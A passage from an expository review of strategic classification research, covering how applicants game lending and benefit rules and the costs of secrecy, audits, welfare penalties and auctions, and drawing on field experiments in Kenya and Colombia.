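| 70 (correct) | 100% | 0.80 |
| 69 | 80% | 0.42 |
| 71 | 99% | 0.78 |

If applicants think the cut-off is 69, everyone who fakes points stops at 69 and is rejected. Their estimate is wrong about only one applicant in a hundred, those who start between 69 and 70. But a fifth of all applicants lose a loan they would have repaid, and nearly all of them have wasted effort faking points. If applicants think the cut-off is 71, the only new mistakes are made by those who start between 50 and 51 and wrongly conclude that they can't get a loan.

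Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the learner's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the rule is public. They prove that everyone whose result depends on secrecy is accepted under the public rule and rejected under the secret one. Secrecy can therefore improve accuracy only by rejecting unqualified people whom the public rule accepts by mistake. If the share of people whose results change is more than twice the error rate of the public rule, secrecy must reduce accuracy, because fewer than half of those changes can correct a mistake.

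One experiment used 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper, with the platform's own risk ratings as the true labels and simulated responses from applicants. When each applicant saw only a few other people's results, keeping the decision rule secret lowered the learner's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The reduction was still about 4 points when each applicant saw 4,096 results. When applicants saw few results, the secret rule rejected about half of the qualified people whom a public rule would have accepted.

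Prosper also recorded who knew whom, so Ghalme and colleagues could trace individual cases. One user would have been approved without changing anything, but all but one of her contacts had been denied loans. This gave her a false picture of the rule, and in the simulation she changed her features in a way that got her rejected. Another could have made the changes she needed but thought they were too demanding. Secrecy therefore harms people with few contacts the most, even if their finances are as good as anyone else's.

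Part of the accuracy lost through secrecy comes from the learner's mistaken belief that agents know the rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that a learner that could predict how agents will misread its rule could train for those responses instead. But hiding the rule usually makes their responses harder to predict. Their results show that a learner can't assume secrecy is a harmless precaution, though they also found cases in which it improved accuracy. Secrecy does have the practical advantage of requiring no commitment, whereas a learner that publishes its rule has to keep to it.

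### Recommendations that people have reason to follow

A learner can also keep its rule private and still tell each person something useful. In *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the learner recommends an action, such as paying off a debt, and commits in advance to how its recommendations will depend on the actual rule. Agents know this policy and have a rough idea of what the rule might be, so they can work out whether following the advice is in their interest. Harris and colleagues prove that neither side is worse off on average than if the learner said nothing, and the learner can be much better off.

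For example, suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant and paying off a debt would cost her 0.5. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the bank will reject her unless she pays off the debt, and a 70% chance that it will accept her anyway. In either case, the bank would like her to pay, because that would make her a safer borrower.

- If the bank says nothing, she takes the risk and doesn't pay. Her expected utility is 0.70.
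- If the bank publishes its rule, she pays only when she has to, which is 30% of the time. Her expected utility is 0.85.
- If the bank recommends payment whenever it is necessary and also in three sevenths of the cases where it isn't, she gets this advice 60% of the time. Half of the time it is correct, which makes it just worth following. Her expected utility is 0.70.

The bank prefers the third policy because it makes her pay twice as often as publishing the rule would. But she is no better off than if the bank had said nothing, and worse off than if it had published the rule. So persuasion is guaranteed to harm nobody only when compared with silence. As with a stricter cut-off, she could gain from the extra payments only if they protected her from a default she hadn't foreseen.

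The policy also depends on the bank not giving the advice too often. The bank would like to recommend payment even when it is unnecessary. If it always did, applicants would learn nothing from the advice, so they would ignore it and stop paying. An individual applicant can't check how often the bank recommends unnecessary payments, so she has to rely on the bank's reputation or on an outside auditor who can compare the recommendations with the rule.

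## What does it cost to build agents' welfare into the learner's objective?

A learner that optimizes only for accuracy helps agents only when doing so also makes its decisions more accurate, as some changes in timing or precision do. It can instead include agents' welfare in its training objective. How much accuracy it loses depends on how many different rules are nearly as accurate as the best one, and on how well it estimates how burdensome effort is for agents.

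### Adding a penalty for harm to agents

The simplest method is to train the rule to minimise

errors after agents respond + λ · harm to agents,

where the harm could be social burden. The larger λ is, the more errors the learner will accept to reduce harm.

If the learner can vary only a single threshold, the best threshold under the penalty lies between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy. For the second lender, a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 on social burden lowers the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.66. Accuracy falls only from 75.0% to 74.2%, because it changes little near its peak, while burden falls by 31%.

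With many features, finding the best rule is harder. Training algorithms usually improve a rule through many small adjustments, and for each one they need to know how the result would change. But agents respond in jumps. A slightly stricter rule may make no difference to an agent, or it may make her give up entirely. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, get around this in three steps:

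1. They replace the yes-or-no decision in the agent's utility with a smooth curve, so that coming closer to acceptance already has some value.
2. They find her best response to this curve by solving a series of simpler problems, each with a single peak.
3. They differentiate the last solution, which tells the algorithm how far her response would shift if the rule changed slightly.

They tested the method on data about users of a social network, some of whom were spammers. A standard linear classifier classified about 81% of users correctly when nobody gamed it, but only about 54% once simulated users responded to it. The new method brought accuracy back to about 80%.

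Because the algorithm can predict how agents will respond to any rule, it can also calculate how the rule affects them. Levanon and Rosenfeld tested three penalties on credit card data: one for low average utility, one for social burden, and one for lack of recourse, meaning the rule rejects a person both before and after she responds. In each case, a mild penalty greatly improved the outcome for agents at "little or no cost to accuracy", while stronger penalties reduced accuracy more.

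A mild penalty on agents' burden can leave the learner's accuracy almost unchanged, because equally accurate rules can impose very different burdens. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and a lender can judge applicants by a payment score or a savings score. Unqualified applicants have 0 on both. Qualified ones have 0.2 on the payment score and 1 on the savings score. Raising either score by a point costs 1. With a cut-off just above 1 on either score, no unqualified applicant finds faking worthwhile, so the lender makes no mistakes. But qualified applicants must spend about 0.8 if the lender uses the payment score, and almost nothing if it uses the savings score. A lender that trains only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the savings score, but adding even a tiny penalty on burden would lead it to choose that score.

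However, the learner must know how much it costs people to make changes. In one artificial test, Levanon and Rosenfeld gave the learner an estimate of these costs that was four times too high. Its accuracy was 74%, compared with nearly 100% when it knew the true costs. Training for the worst case within a range of plausible costs raised accuracy to 91%. A wrong cost estimate would also distort the penalty, because the learner would misjudge how much harm each rule does.

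### Limiting the difference between groups

Penalizing average burden can still leave one group with most of it. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, therefore limit the difference in burden between two groups. They measure a group's burden as the average over all its members or over only its qualified members.

The usual fairness constraints don't achieve this. A constraint on acceptance rates concerns how many people the rule rejects, but burden also depends on how far those people are from being accepted. Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly from 40 to 80 and group B's from 0 to 80, and each point below the cut-off adds 0.05 to a person's burden. Cut-offs of 60 for group A and 40 for group B accept half of each group. Rejected members fall short by an average of 10 points in group A and 20 in group B. Averaged over the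 whole group, burden is 0.25 in group A and 0.50 in group B, even though group B has the lower cut-off. To equalise burden by changing only group B's cut-off, the learner would have to lower it to about 28 and accept 65% of the group.

Keswani and Celis found the same problem in the FICO credit scores that Milli and colleagues had used. They tried every pair of whole-number cut-offs from 1 to 100, one for Black borrowers and one for white borrowers, and measured burden in score points. Among the rules with nearly equal acceptance rates, the gap in burden ranged from 12 points in favour of Black borrowers to 30 points against them. The most accurate rule overall was right 88% of the time. With their constraint on burden, the best rule was right 86% of the time and the gap almost disappeared.

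They also used data on 251,000 Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000, assuming that any change of features cost Black people twice as much as white people. Ordinary training was 84% accurate and left a burden gap of 2.23 on their cost scale. Requiring equal selection rates halved the gap to 1.12. The constraint on burden reduced it to 0.04 with 82% accuracy, but it also made the selection rate 24 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people, whereas under ordinary training it was 11 points lower. Equalizing burdens can therefore conflict with equalizing selection rates.

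Building in welfare may have drawbacks beyond the loss of two percentage points of accuracy in each test. Keswani and Celis measured accuracy on people's recorded features, before any response, so we can't tell from their figures how many unqualified people would game the new rules. The FICO result also needs a separate cut-off for each group, which anti-discrimination law often forbids. And constraining the gap between groups doesn't guarantee that anyone's burden falls, because a learner can also close the gap by making the rule harsher for the better-placed group. Adding a penalty on total burden would guard against this.

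### Checking what people report

A learner can make gaming less attractive without changing its rule by checking some of what people report. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies an agency that scores people partly on information they report, such as a history of drug use in an application for housing. A person who lies is penalized only if an audit catches her. She then loses the benefit, worth 1, and pays a fine c.

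If the agency audits her with probability p, a successful lie is worth 1 − p − pc on average. Lying therefore doesn't pay if

p ≥ 1/(1 + c).

With a fine of 4, the agency must audit one in five.

When everyone above a threshold receives the benefit, the best policy is to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. A report is suspicious if, given what the agency already knows, the person could have gained by lying. Every lie that gets a person over the threshold is worth the same to her, so if the probabilities differed, liars would choose the lie the agency checked least. Identifying suspicious reports can be computationally hard, and determining whether any policy would make everyone honest is even harder.

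If the policy stops everyone from lying, every audit falls on an honest person. In the model, audits are always right and don't burden honest people. But in some of the audits that Estornell and colleagues describe, caseworkers ask an applicant's associates about her behaviour and drug use, which many honest applicants would mind.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model an audit as adding to the expected cost of gaming. In their example, a rejected applicant could earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, exaggerate her income at a cost of 0.3, or exaggerate her assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught would leave her 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, exaggerating her assets costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so she does that. If it detects 40%, the same lie costs 1.0, so she earns the credential. Detection rates of 20%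 for assets and 15% for income would be enough to make either lie cost as much as the credential.

Audits could remove the burden on the first invented lender's qualified applicants. If the lender detects 20% of fakes, and applicants who are caught lose the loan and receive a penalty worth 4, nobody gains by faking points. The lender can then lower its cut-off from 70 to 50 without making mistakes, which raises the utility of qualified applicants from 0.80 to 1.00. But since the lender already made no mistakes at 70, it would pay for the audits and only its applicants would benefit.

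Ebrahimi and Franceschetti likewise find that audits add little if the learner can raise its requirement beyond the reach of unqualified agents. Audits help the learner most when a feature is informative but easy to fake and has a maximum that anyone can reach. Their measure of the value of audits counts correct decisions but not agents' effort, so it leaves out the gain to the first lender's applicants.

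Mistakes reduce this gain. Suppose the lender wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants, a tenth of the rate at which it catches fakes. Each applicant wrongly flagged loses 5, so qualified applicants lose 0.10 on average, half of what they gained. If the lender wrongly flags 4%, they lose the whole gain. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, in a simple version of their model, if deterrence is worthwhile at all, the best amount of auditing is just enough to stop gaming, and any more only harms honest people.

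They also find that a firm and a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would choose different penalties. Detecting 10% of fakes and making each caught applicant lose 10 deters as much gaming as detecting 20% and making each lose 5. The firm prefers the severe penalty because it saves on inspections, while the planner prefers more inspections and a milder penalty, assuming that doubling a penalty more than doubles the harm to someone wrongly accused.

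The two sides' interests are closer when someone other than the learner sets the fine. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (2023) proves that, with fixed fines and a fixed classifier, the audit policy that is best for the learner also leads the most people to improve instead of lying. The proof assumes that audits never make mistakes. Chen and colleagues prefer subsidies for improvement, partly because subsidies can't punish an honest person by mistake.

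### Auctioning correct predictions

So far the learner has needed to know how burdensome agents' effort is, but not how much each agent values the outcome. Sadi and colleagues study users who all want a correct prediction but value it differently. They ask how a learner can maximise the total value of its correct predictions without knowing those values. If the learner asked users for them, everyone would report the highest possible value.

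Their solution is to hold an auction among the users in the training data. Each user i bids an amount bᵢ, and the learner trains a classifier f that minimises

(1/m) Σ bᵢ · ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λR(f),

where m is the number of users, ℓ is the loss on each user's prediction and R is a standard term that prevents overfitting. In ordinary training, every user has the same weight. Here a user who bids twice as much has twice the weight. Later users get predictions from the finished classifier without bidding or paying.

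For the auction to work, a user who raises her bid must never lose a correct prediction as a result. Suppose training chooses classifier f when she bids b, and classifier g when she bids a larger amount b′. Then f has the lower total at b, and g has the lower total at b′. The other users' bids are the same in both cases, so adding these two inequalities cancels everything except her own losses and leaves

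(b′ − b) · (her loss under g − her loss under f) ≤ 0.

Her loss under g is therefore no higher than under f. With the usual loss functions, a correct prediction cannot become wrong.

A user who gets a correct prediction pays her *critical bid*, the lowest bid that would still have secured it given what everyone else bid. Users with wrong predictions pay nothing. A user's best strategy is then to bid her true value, whatever others do, because her bid affects whether she gets a correct prediction but not how much she pays for it.

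For example, three patients have identical medical records, so the classifier must give them all the same diagnosis. Ana and Ben are healthy, and Cleo is ill.

| User | Value of a correct prediction | Training for accuracy | Auction | Payment | Value minus payment in the auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 6 | Wrong | Right | 5 | 1 |

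A classifier trained for accuracy diagnoses all three as healthy, which is right for two of them and worth 5 in total. In the auction, Cleo's bid of 6 exceeds the others' combined 5, so the classifier diagnoses all three as ill. Cleo pays 5, because any lower bid would have lost.

If Ana bids 4 instead of 2, she and Ben together outbid Cleo. But Ana's critical bid is then 3, so she pays 3 for a prediction worth 2 to her. If Ana and Ben both bid 10, however, each would have won even with a bid of zero, because the other's bid alone exceeds Cleo's. Both get a correct prediction and pay nothing. The auction therefore gives no individual a reason to lie, but it doesn't stop users from lying together.

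The payment also lowers users' welfare. After paying, the three users have a total of 1, compared with 5 under training for accuracy. The learner could return the money in some other way, but Sadi and colleagues treat payments as a loss to keep small. In each later group of three similar users, correct predictions are worth 6 instead of 5 and nobody pays, so users as a whole recover the loss after four such groups.

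### How many users have to pay?

Each bid has less influence when there are more users. Sadi and colleagues prove that expected total payments stay below a fixed limit, however large the training sample is, for a common type of linear classifier. Support vector machines and logistic regression are both of this type when they include a standard penalty on large weights.

A user pays only if the classifier is right about her but would be wrong if she bid zero. Setting one bid to zero changes each user's score by at most an amount proportional to 1/m, where m is the sample size, so only users within that distance of the decision boundary might have to pay. If the sample doubles, this band halves in width while the density of users doubles, so the number of users inside it stays about the same. The proof requires users' features to be bounded, not too concentrated, and somewhat informative about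 the label.

The opposite holds for *nearest-neighbour* classifiers, which predict each user's label by a weighted vote among the k most similar users. If labels are noisy in some region, the votes around a user there will sometimes nearly cancel out, so her own bid decides the result. Because k stays fixed as the sample grows, each bid keeps its influence, as in the example with three patients. Sadi and colleagues prove that total payments grow at least in proportion to the number of users. The cost of learning what people value therefore depends heavily on the choice of algorithm.

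Their experiments with linear methods agree with the theorem. On artificial data, the number of paying users soon stopped growing as the sample grew, and was lower when the classes were easier to tell apart. On American income data, at most about 20 users paid, and their share fell from 1.5% towards zero.

Sadi and colleagues also compared training for welfare with training for accuracy on the income data. When they based each user's value on hours worked, training for welfare raised welfare by up to 5% with little loss of accuracy. When they gave everyone with a positive label a higher value, welfare rose by as much as 23%, but accuracy fell by 21%. The model made correct predictions for more high-value users and fewer low-value ones. The researchers simulated these values, so the size of the gain depends on how much variation they chose.

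The few users who pay are those who are hard to classify, while everyone else benefits for free. Sadi and colleagues suggest that the learner could cover the payments itself. They also warn that poor users may be unable to bid what a correct prediction is worth to them, and that payments may fall more heavily on some social groups. The auction also requires the learner to know the bidders' true labels, in which case it could simply tell them the answer. The auction makes most sense if bidders will keep using the classifier for similar questions.

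The auction doesn't resolve the conflict between a lender and its applicants, because it works only when everyone wants a correct prediction. An applicant who expects to default wants the lender to be wrong about her. If she raised her bid, the classifier would put more weight on getting her case right and would be more likely to reject her, so she would do better to bid zero. The auction can determine which users get correct answers, but not how many unqualified people a lender should accept to spare qualified ones the effort.

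### Making welfare a principle of machine learning

In a position paper that first appeared in 2025, Rosenfeld and Xu argue that welfare should guide machine learning in all social settings. They would add it to three established concerns: whether an algorithm finds the best model it can (optimisation), whether the model works on new data (generalisation), and how wide a range of patterns it can represent (expressivity). All three affect how many people get correct predictions, but not which people get them.

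Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a school that has money to help some students pass their final exam. It trains a model to predict which students would benefit and selects them. Even if the predictions are accurate, selected students may decline and leave places empty, or students may compete to appear suitable. The model also does not account for how much passing the exam matters to each student. Rosenfeld and Xu want researchers to look for such problems as routinely as they now check for overfitting.

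Accuracy is itself a measure of welfare that gives everyone equal weight, so anyone who objects that welfare requires value judgements must accept that accuracy does too. This is a good reply to the claim that accuracy is neutral, but it doesn't show which weights would be better.

Nor is it obvious how to compare one person's utility with another's. Rosenfeld and Xu list several ways to combine utilities, including the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose two rules give Ed and Fay the following utilities:

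| Rule | Ed | Fay | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Rule X has the higher average, but rule Y is better on the other two measures. If Fay's utilities should be twice as large, rule Y also has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.65. The geometric mean avoids part of this problem because it ranks the rules in the same order whatever units we use for each person, but we still have to decide what counts as zero utility for each of them.

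Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge these and other objections, such as the assumption that people act rationally and the difficulty of evaluating policies. They don't claim to have answered them all. They see alternatives, such as Amartya Sen's focus on what people are able to do and be, as complementary to their approach.

Rosenfeld and Xu resist two other objections more firmly. The first is that better data and models will eventually solve these problems without special attention to welfare. They reply that no prediction can create more jobs or loans, though they admit they "may be proven wrong". The second is that computer scientists should build accurate models and leave policymakers to decide how to use them. Rosenfeld and Xu agree that the two fields need independent work, but doubt that this is enough, because fairness researchers have already found that they had to build social aims into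 training itself. Levanon and Rosenfeld's penalties support this reply, because when accurate models differ widely in their burden on agents, a policymaker who receives only one finished model cannot choose among them.

### Who chooses the weights, and why would a learner comply?

Rosenfeld and Xu leave the weights to a *social planner*, such as a government or a firm's management. They say that designers of learning systems should give planners a range of efficient options rather than impose their own values. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the political question to the planner, and a bank's managers would probably choose different weights from a regulator.

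A profit-seeking learner has little reason to adopt welfare weights that reduce its profit. Chen and colleagues found that such a learner often withholds advice that would help rejected applicants improve, and they expect a learner that controls its own audits and subsidies to put its own interests first. Rosenfeld and Xu accept that many platforms will pursue profit, sometimes by exploiting their users' weaknesses, and that nobody can simply impose welfare on a system. They expect planners to rely on laws and incentives. The possible tools they list include monitoring, subsidies, licensing, audits of the learner and disclosure requirements.

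A charge on burden would be one such incentive. If a regulator charged the second lender 0.1 per unit of burden, with the charge in the same units as accuracy, the lender would choose a threshold of 0.66 even if it didn't share the regulator's values. This is the same threshold it would choose if it cared about burden with a λ of 0.1. For audits, a regulator could cap the penalties so that a firm had to deter gaming by checking more often.

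However, the regulator would have to measure the burden before charging for it. That includes the burden on qualified people whom the lender rejects, but nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The lender also knows more than the regulator about its applicants and its rule, and it would gain by understating the burden. A cap on the threshold would be easier to enforce if the lender used a single score, but a lender that used many features could comply with the cap and still reward whatever is hardest for honest applicants to change.

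## What has been measured with real people?

Most results on the trade-off come from proofs, or from simulations in which a program assigns each applicant her best response. A few studies have observed real people responding to a rule, and one field experiment also estimated what the responses cost them. A regulator would need this kind of estimate before it could charge a lender for the burden its rule imposes.

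### Paying people in Nairobi to game an algorithm

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,557 adults in Nairobi in 2019 and early 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including their calls, texts and battery levels. The app imitated Kenya's "digital credit" lenders, which use such data to decide on small loans. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind at the time. These lenders have good reason to worry about gaming, since one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and then took $30,000 in a day.

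Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash instead. The experiment had three kinds of week, and participants were assigned tasks at random.

1. In control weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones. This showed their natural behaviour.
2. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The amount varied at random. The less people changed their behaviour for a given reward, the more costly the change must have been to them.
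3. In the final weeks, the app paid up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that the participant had a high income, was intelligent, or had some other characteristic. Some of the rules came from ordinary training. Others used the costs estimated in the second step to anticipate gaming. Some participants saw the rule and others did not.

Each rule used at most three behaviours. The ordinary rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts, and deducted money for outgoing texts. The rule designed to account for gaming put much less weight on outgoing texts, because people can easily send fewer of them.

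The table gives the results for all the characteristics together. The error is the typical gap between what a participant received and what her true characteristics warranted.

| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed | Average payment when disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 | $3.96 |
| Anticipates gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 | $3.54 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. If the payer switched to the rule that anticipates gaming and disclosed it, error would rise by only 9%. The difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant for all characteristics together, but not for income alone.

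These figures may overstate how well the method works. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they chose characteristics partly because the two kinds of rule differed for them, which favours characteristics whose rules are easy to game. The predictions were also weak to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in participants' incomes.

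### What the participants gained and lost

The rule that anticipated gaming was more accurate. It paid participants 42 cents a week less on average, but it also gave them less reason to spend effort on gaming. The experiment didn't record that effort, though its cost estimates allow a rough calculation.

Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behaviour by d units costs ½cd², where c differs between behaviours. If a rule pays β for each unit, the participant does best to change her behaviour by

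d = β/c.

This brings her β²/c in extra payments and costs her half that. For example, the ordinary income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the estimate of c for sent texts is 0.035. A typical participant would therefore send 11 fewer texts a week and receive an extra 4.5 cents, at a cost of 2.2 cents. Across all the behaviours in each rule, gaming would cost her about 2.7 cents a week under the ordinary income rule and 0.6 cents under the one that anticipates gaming.

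Participants in this model keep half of what they gain by gaming. When a rule becomes harder to game, the effort they save can make up for at most half of the payments they lose. If the 42 cents reflect a real difference between the rules and not chance, participants were worse off under the more accurate rule, and their interests conflicted with the payer's, as theory predicts. The payer would say, however, that the lost money was never meant for them.

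The conflict in the theorem of Milli and colleagues, however, comes from raising a threshold. The Kenyan rules had none, so the experiment doesn't test what happens to qualified people when a lender raises its cut-off. The defence consisted mostly of giving less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. Frankel and Kartik had predicted that this would reduce the effort people put into gaming, and the calculation above is consistent with their prediction.

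The rules in the experiment also used participants' costs only to predict what they would do. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the 2020 version of the same study, shows how a payer that cared about these costs could add them to its objective. It also points out that a firm might be content with a rule that makes everyone waste effort, because the rule's predictions stay accurate if everyone is equally good at gaming it.

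### Officials who knew the formula

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a census of poor households to calculate a poverty score, which determined who could receive social benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp jump appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold when local officials received the formula. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. Some politicians had also timed the household interviews to suit local elections.

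According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the manipulation amounted to 7% of Colombia's health and social security budget. This is by far the largest loss to a learner in these studies.

Perfect responders would produce this pattern at a threshold, but Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for it in American credit scores and didn't find it. The Colombian officials, like the New York teachers who raised their students' exam scores, knew the rule and could set a score exactly where they wanted it. Borrowers can't do that with their credit scores, which probably explains the difference.

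The standard model also assumes that the person who benefits from a higher score bears the burden of obtaining it. In Colombia, an official could change a household's score without burdening the household, and the official's reward was political. The jump in scores is therefore weak evidence of the burden on poor families. There are anecdotes of families hiding or moving assets, or borrowing children, but nobody can calculate an average burden from them.

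People may also respond to a rule they only suspect exists. In an Indonesian experiment that the Kenyan researchers cite, a census asked some households whether they owned a flat-screen television. In a later survey, these households under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer. Giving a false answer takes almost no effort, so social burden is close to zero for anyone willing to lie, but it is much higher for a poor, honest family that owns a television.

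### Misreading a published rule

Disclosing a rule doesn't ensure that people understand it. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran user studies in which participants learned how much weight a classifier gave to each feature and had a limited budget for changing their features. Each additional step in the same feature used more of the budget than the last, so it was best to spread the budget over several features.

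Participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. This bias was stronger with more features or more unequal weights. When the weights were similar, some participants put too much into whichever feature started lower, as if to even out their scores.

An invented example shows the harm such a bias can do. A lender weights a payment score by 0.7 and a savings score by 0.3 and requires a weighted total of 60, but applicants believe the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The cost of changing a score grows with the square of the change.

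- One applicant has 50 on both scores. She puts too much effort into savings and reaches a total of 60.3. She gets the loan, but it costs her 15% more than the cheapest route.
- Another has a payment score of 41 and a savings score of 71, so her true total is also 50. She thinks it is 54.5, because she overrates her savings. She stops when she believes that she has reached 60, but her true total is only 55.7. The lender rejects her and her effort is wasted.

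The second applicant loses because her strength lies in the feature that people overrate, not because her finances are worse than the first applicant's. If real borrowers make this mistake, a lender could help them by telling each applicant how many points she still needs instead of publishing only the weights.

In these studies, the researchers set the costs of changing features, so the results are evidence of how people respond to a disclosed rule, not of how much a real change would cost them.

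### When a signal becomes cheap

Writing a good job application used to take time, and employers could treat the effort as a sign of a serious or able applicant. Generative AI lets applicants produce the same text with almost no effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines how this affects signalling in the labour market, and *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) provides evidence from cover letters.

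Spence's model shows why the effect on workers could go either way. In his example, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and the others are worth 1. Suppose the signal is an application letter instead of education, and employers pay 2 to anyone whose letter reaches a quality of 1.5 and 1 to everyone else. With the same costs as in his example, productive workers spend 0.75 on the letter and keep 1.25. The others would have to spend 1.5, which would leave them with 0.5, so they don't try to reach that quality and earn 1.

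Suppose an AI tool cuts everyone's writing costs to a tenth. A less productive worker can now produce the same letter at a cost of 0.15, so everyone sends one and employers learn nothing from it. There is a limit to how good a letter can be, so employers can't simply ask for one ten times as good. If they ignore letters and pay everyone a wage equal to average productivity, the outcome depends on how many workers are productive.

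| Share of productive workers | What productive workers keep, before and after | What the others keep, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.25, then 1.50 | 1.00, then 1.50 |
| One fifth | 1.25, then 1.20 | 1.00, then 1.20 |

When productive workers are rare, they lose from the change even though they no longer spend anything on letters. Social burden would not reflect this loss. It falls from 0.75 to zero in both rows because nobody needs to make an effort any more. A study of AI-written applications therefore has to measure who gets hired and at what wage, as well as how much time applicants save.

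Employers break even in this example because they pay the average. A real employer with one vacancy and a hundred applicants would lose more, since it could no longer use the letters to choose between them. It might then require a test or an unpaid trial task, which could burden good applicants more than the letter did.

### Do people behave as the models assume?

The standard model assumes that people know the rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* still described this as a common assumption in June 2026. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on performative prediction, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note that researchers also usually assume that people respond rationally.

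The Kenyan participants knew little about a rule unless the app showed it to them. Only 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded when it was hidden, compared with 75% when it was disclosed. For instance, participants who tried to look like high earners without seeing the rule made about 5 fewer calls a week and sent about 12 more texts, although the rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts. Those who saw it made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. Each of these estimates is imprecise, but the pattern holds across many rules.

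In Nairobi, the rule that anticipated gaming had a smaller error when it was hidden, but in the simulations of Ghalme and colleagues, hiding a rule designed for informed applicants reduced its accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that the Nairobi payments rose gradually with each call or text. A participant who misjudged the rule slightly received slightly less, whereas a loan applicant who stops one point below the cut-off gets nothing. The researchers in Nairobi also made sure that nobody who had seen a rule faced the hidden version later, while real borrowers have years to share what they learn about a rule.

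Participants who saw the rule gamed it less effectively than the model predicted. The researchers estimated that disclosing the ordinary rules would raise their error to $7.78, more than twice the error in control weeks, but the actual error was $4.64. For the rules that anticipated gaming, the predicted error of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13. This supports the warning of Jagadeesan and colleagues that a learner that assumes perfect responses will expect too much gaming and may defend itself too heavily. The defence still helped in this case, because even imperfect gaming did more damage to the ordinary rules than to the rules that anticipated it.

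The costs also differed from those in many models. The number of texts people sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Participants responded less to deductions than to rewards, which a simple cost function doesn't capture.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. People who described themselves as skilled with technology had an advantage of only 9%, so the payer couldn't have predicted most of this variation from what it knew about them. Frankel and Kartik's argument for flatter rules depends on such differences, and Björkegren and colleagues found that much of the benefit of their method came from accounting for them.

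A learner that can't run an experiment might ask people how costly various changes would be. The researchers asked 171 respondents, including academics, research assistants and online workers. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations where people gamed the rules, rules based on these answers still predicted income much better than the ordinary rule, and predicted intelligence about equally well. Rough guesses may therefore be enough to protect the learner, but they would be a poor basis for a charge on burden, which depends on the actual amounts.

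### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured how much qualified people had to spend to be accepted before and after a learner defended its rule against gaming. The theorem on accuracy and burden is mainly about this quantity. The FICO case study assumed the costs instead of measuring them.

The Kenyan experiment came closest, because it recorded participants' true characteristics and natural behaviour and estimated their costs. One could use these data to calculate what a high earner would have had to spend to receive a given payment, such as $5, under each rule. But because phone use hardly predicted income, many high earners would have started far from qualifying for that payment, and one could infer little from the result about a lender with good data.

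A direct test would need real applicants and a real cut-off. A lender could randomly assign applicants to its old rule or its hardened one, publish both, and ask a sample from each group how much time and money they had spent. It would also have to lend to some people it would normally reject, to learn which of them were qualified. That would cost the lender money and expose some borrowers to default, so the experiment would have to be small or someone else would have to cover the losses.

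Such a test could also fill two other gaps. Sending fewer texts can't raise anyone's income, so the changes that the Kenyan app rewarded were almost all gaming. The experiment therefore couldn't measure how much effort a stricter rule turns into real improvement. Nobody in the experiment received a loan either, so there were no defaults from which to measure the harm of an undeserved acceptance. Góis and colleagues' case for stricter rules depends on that harm, which remains an assumption.
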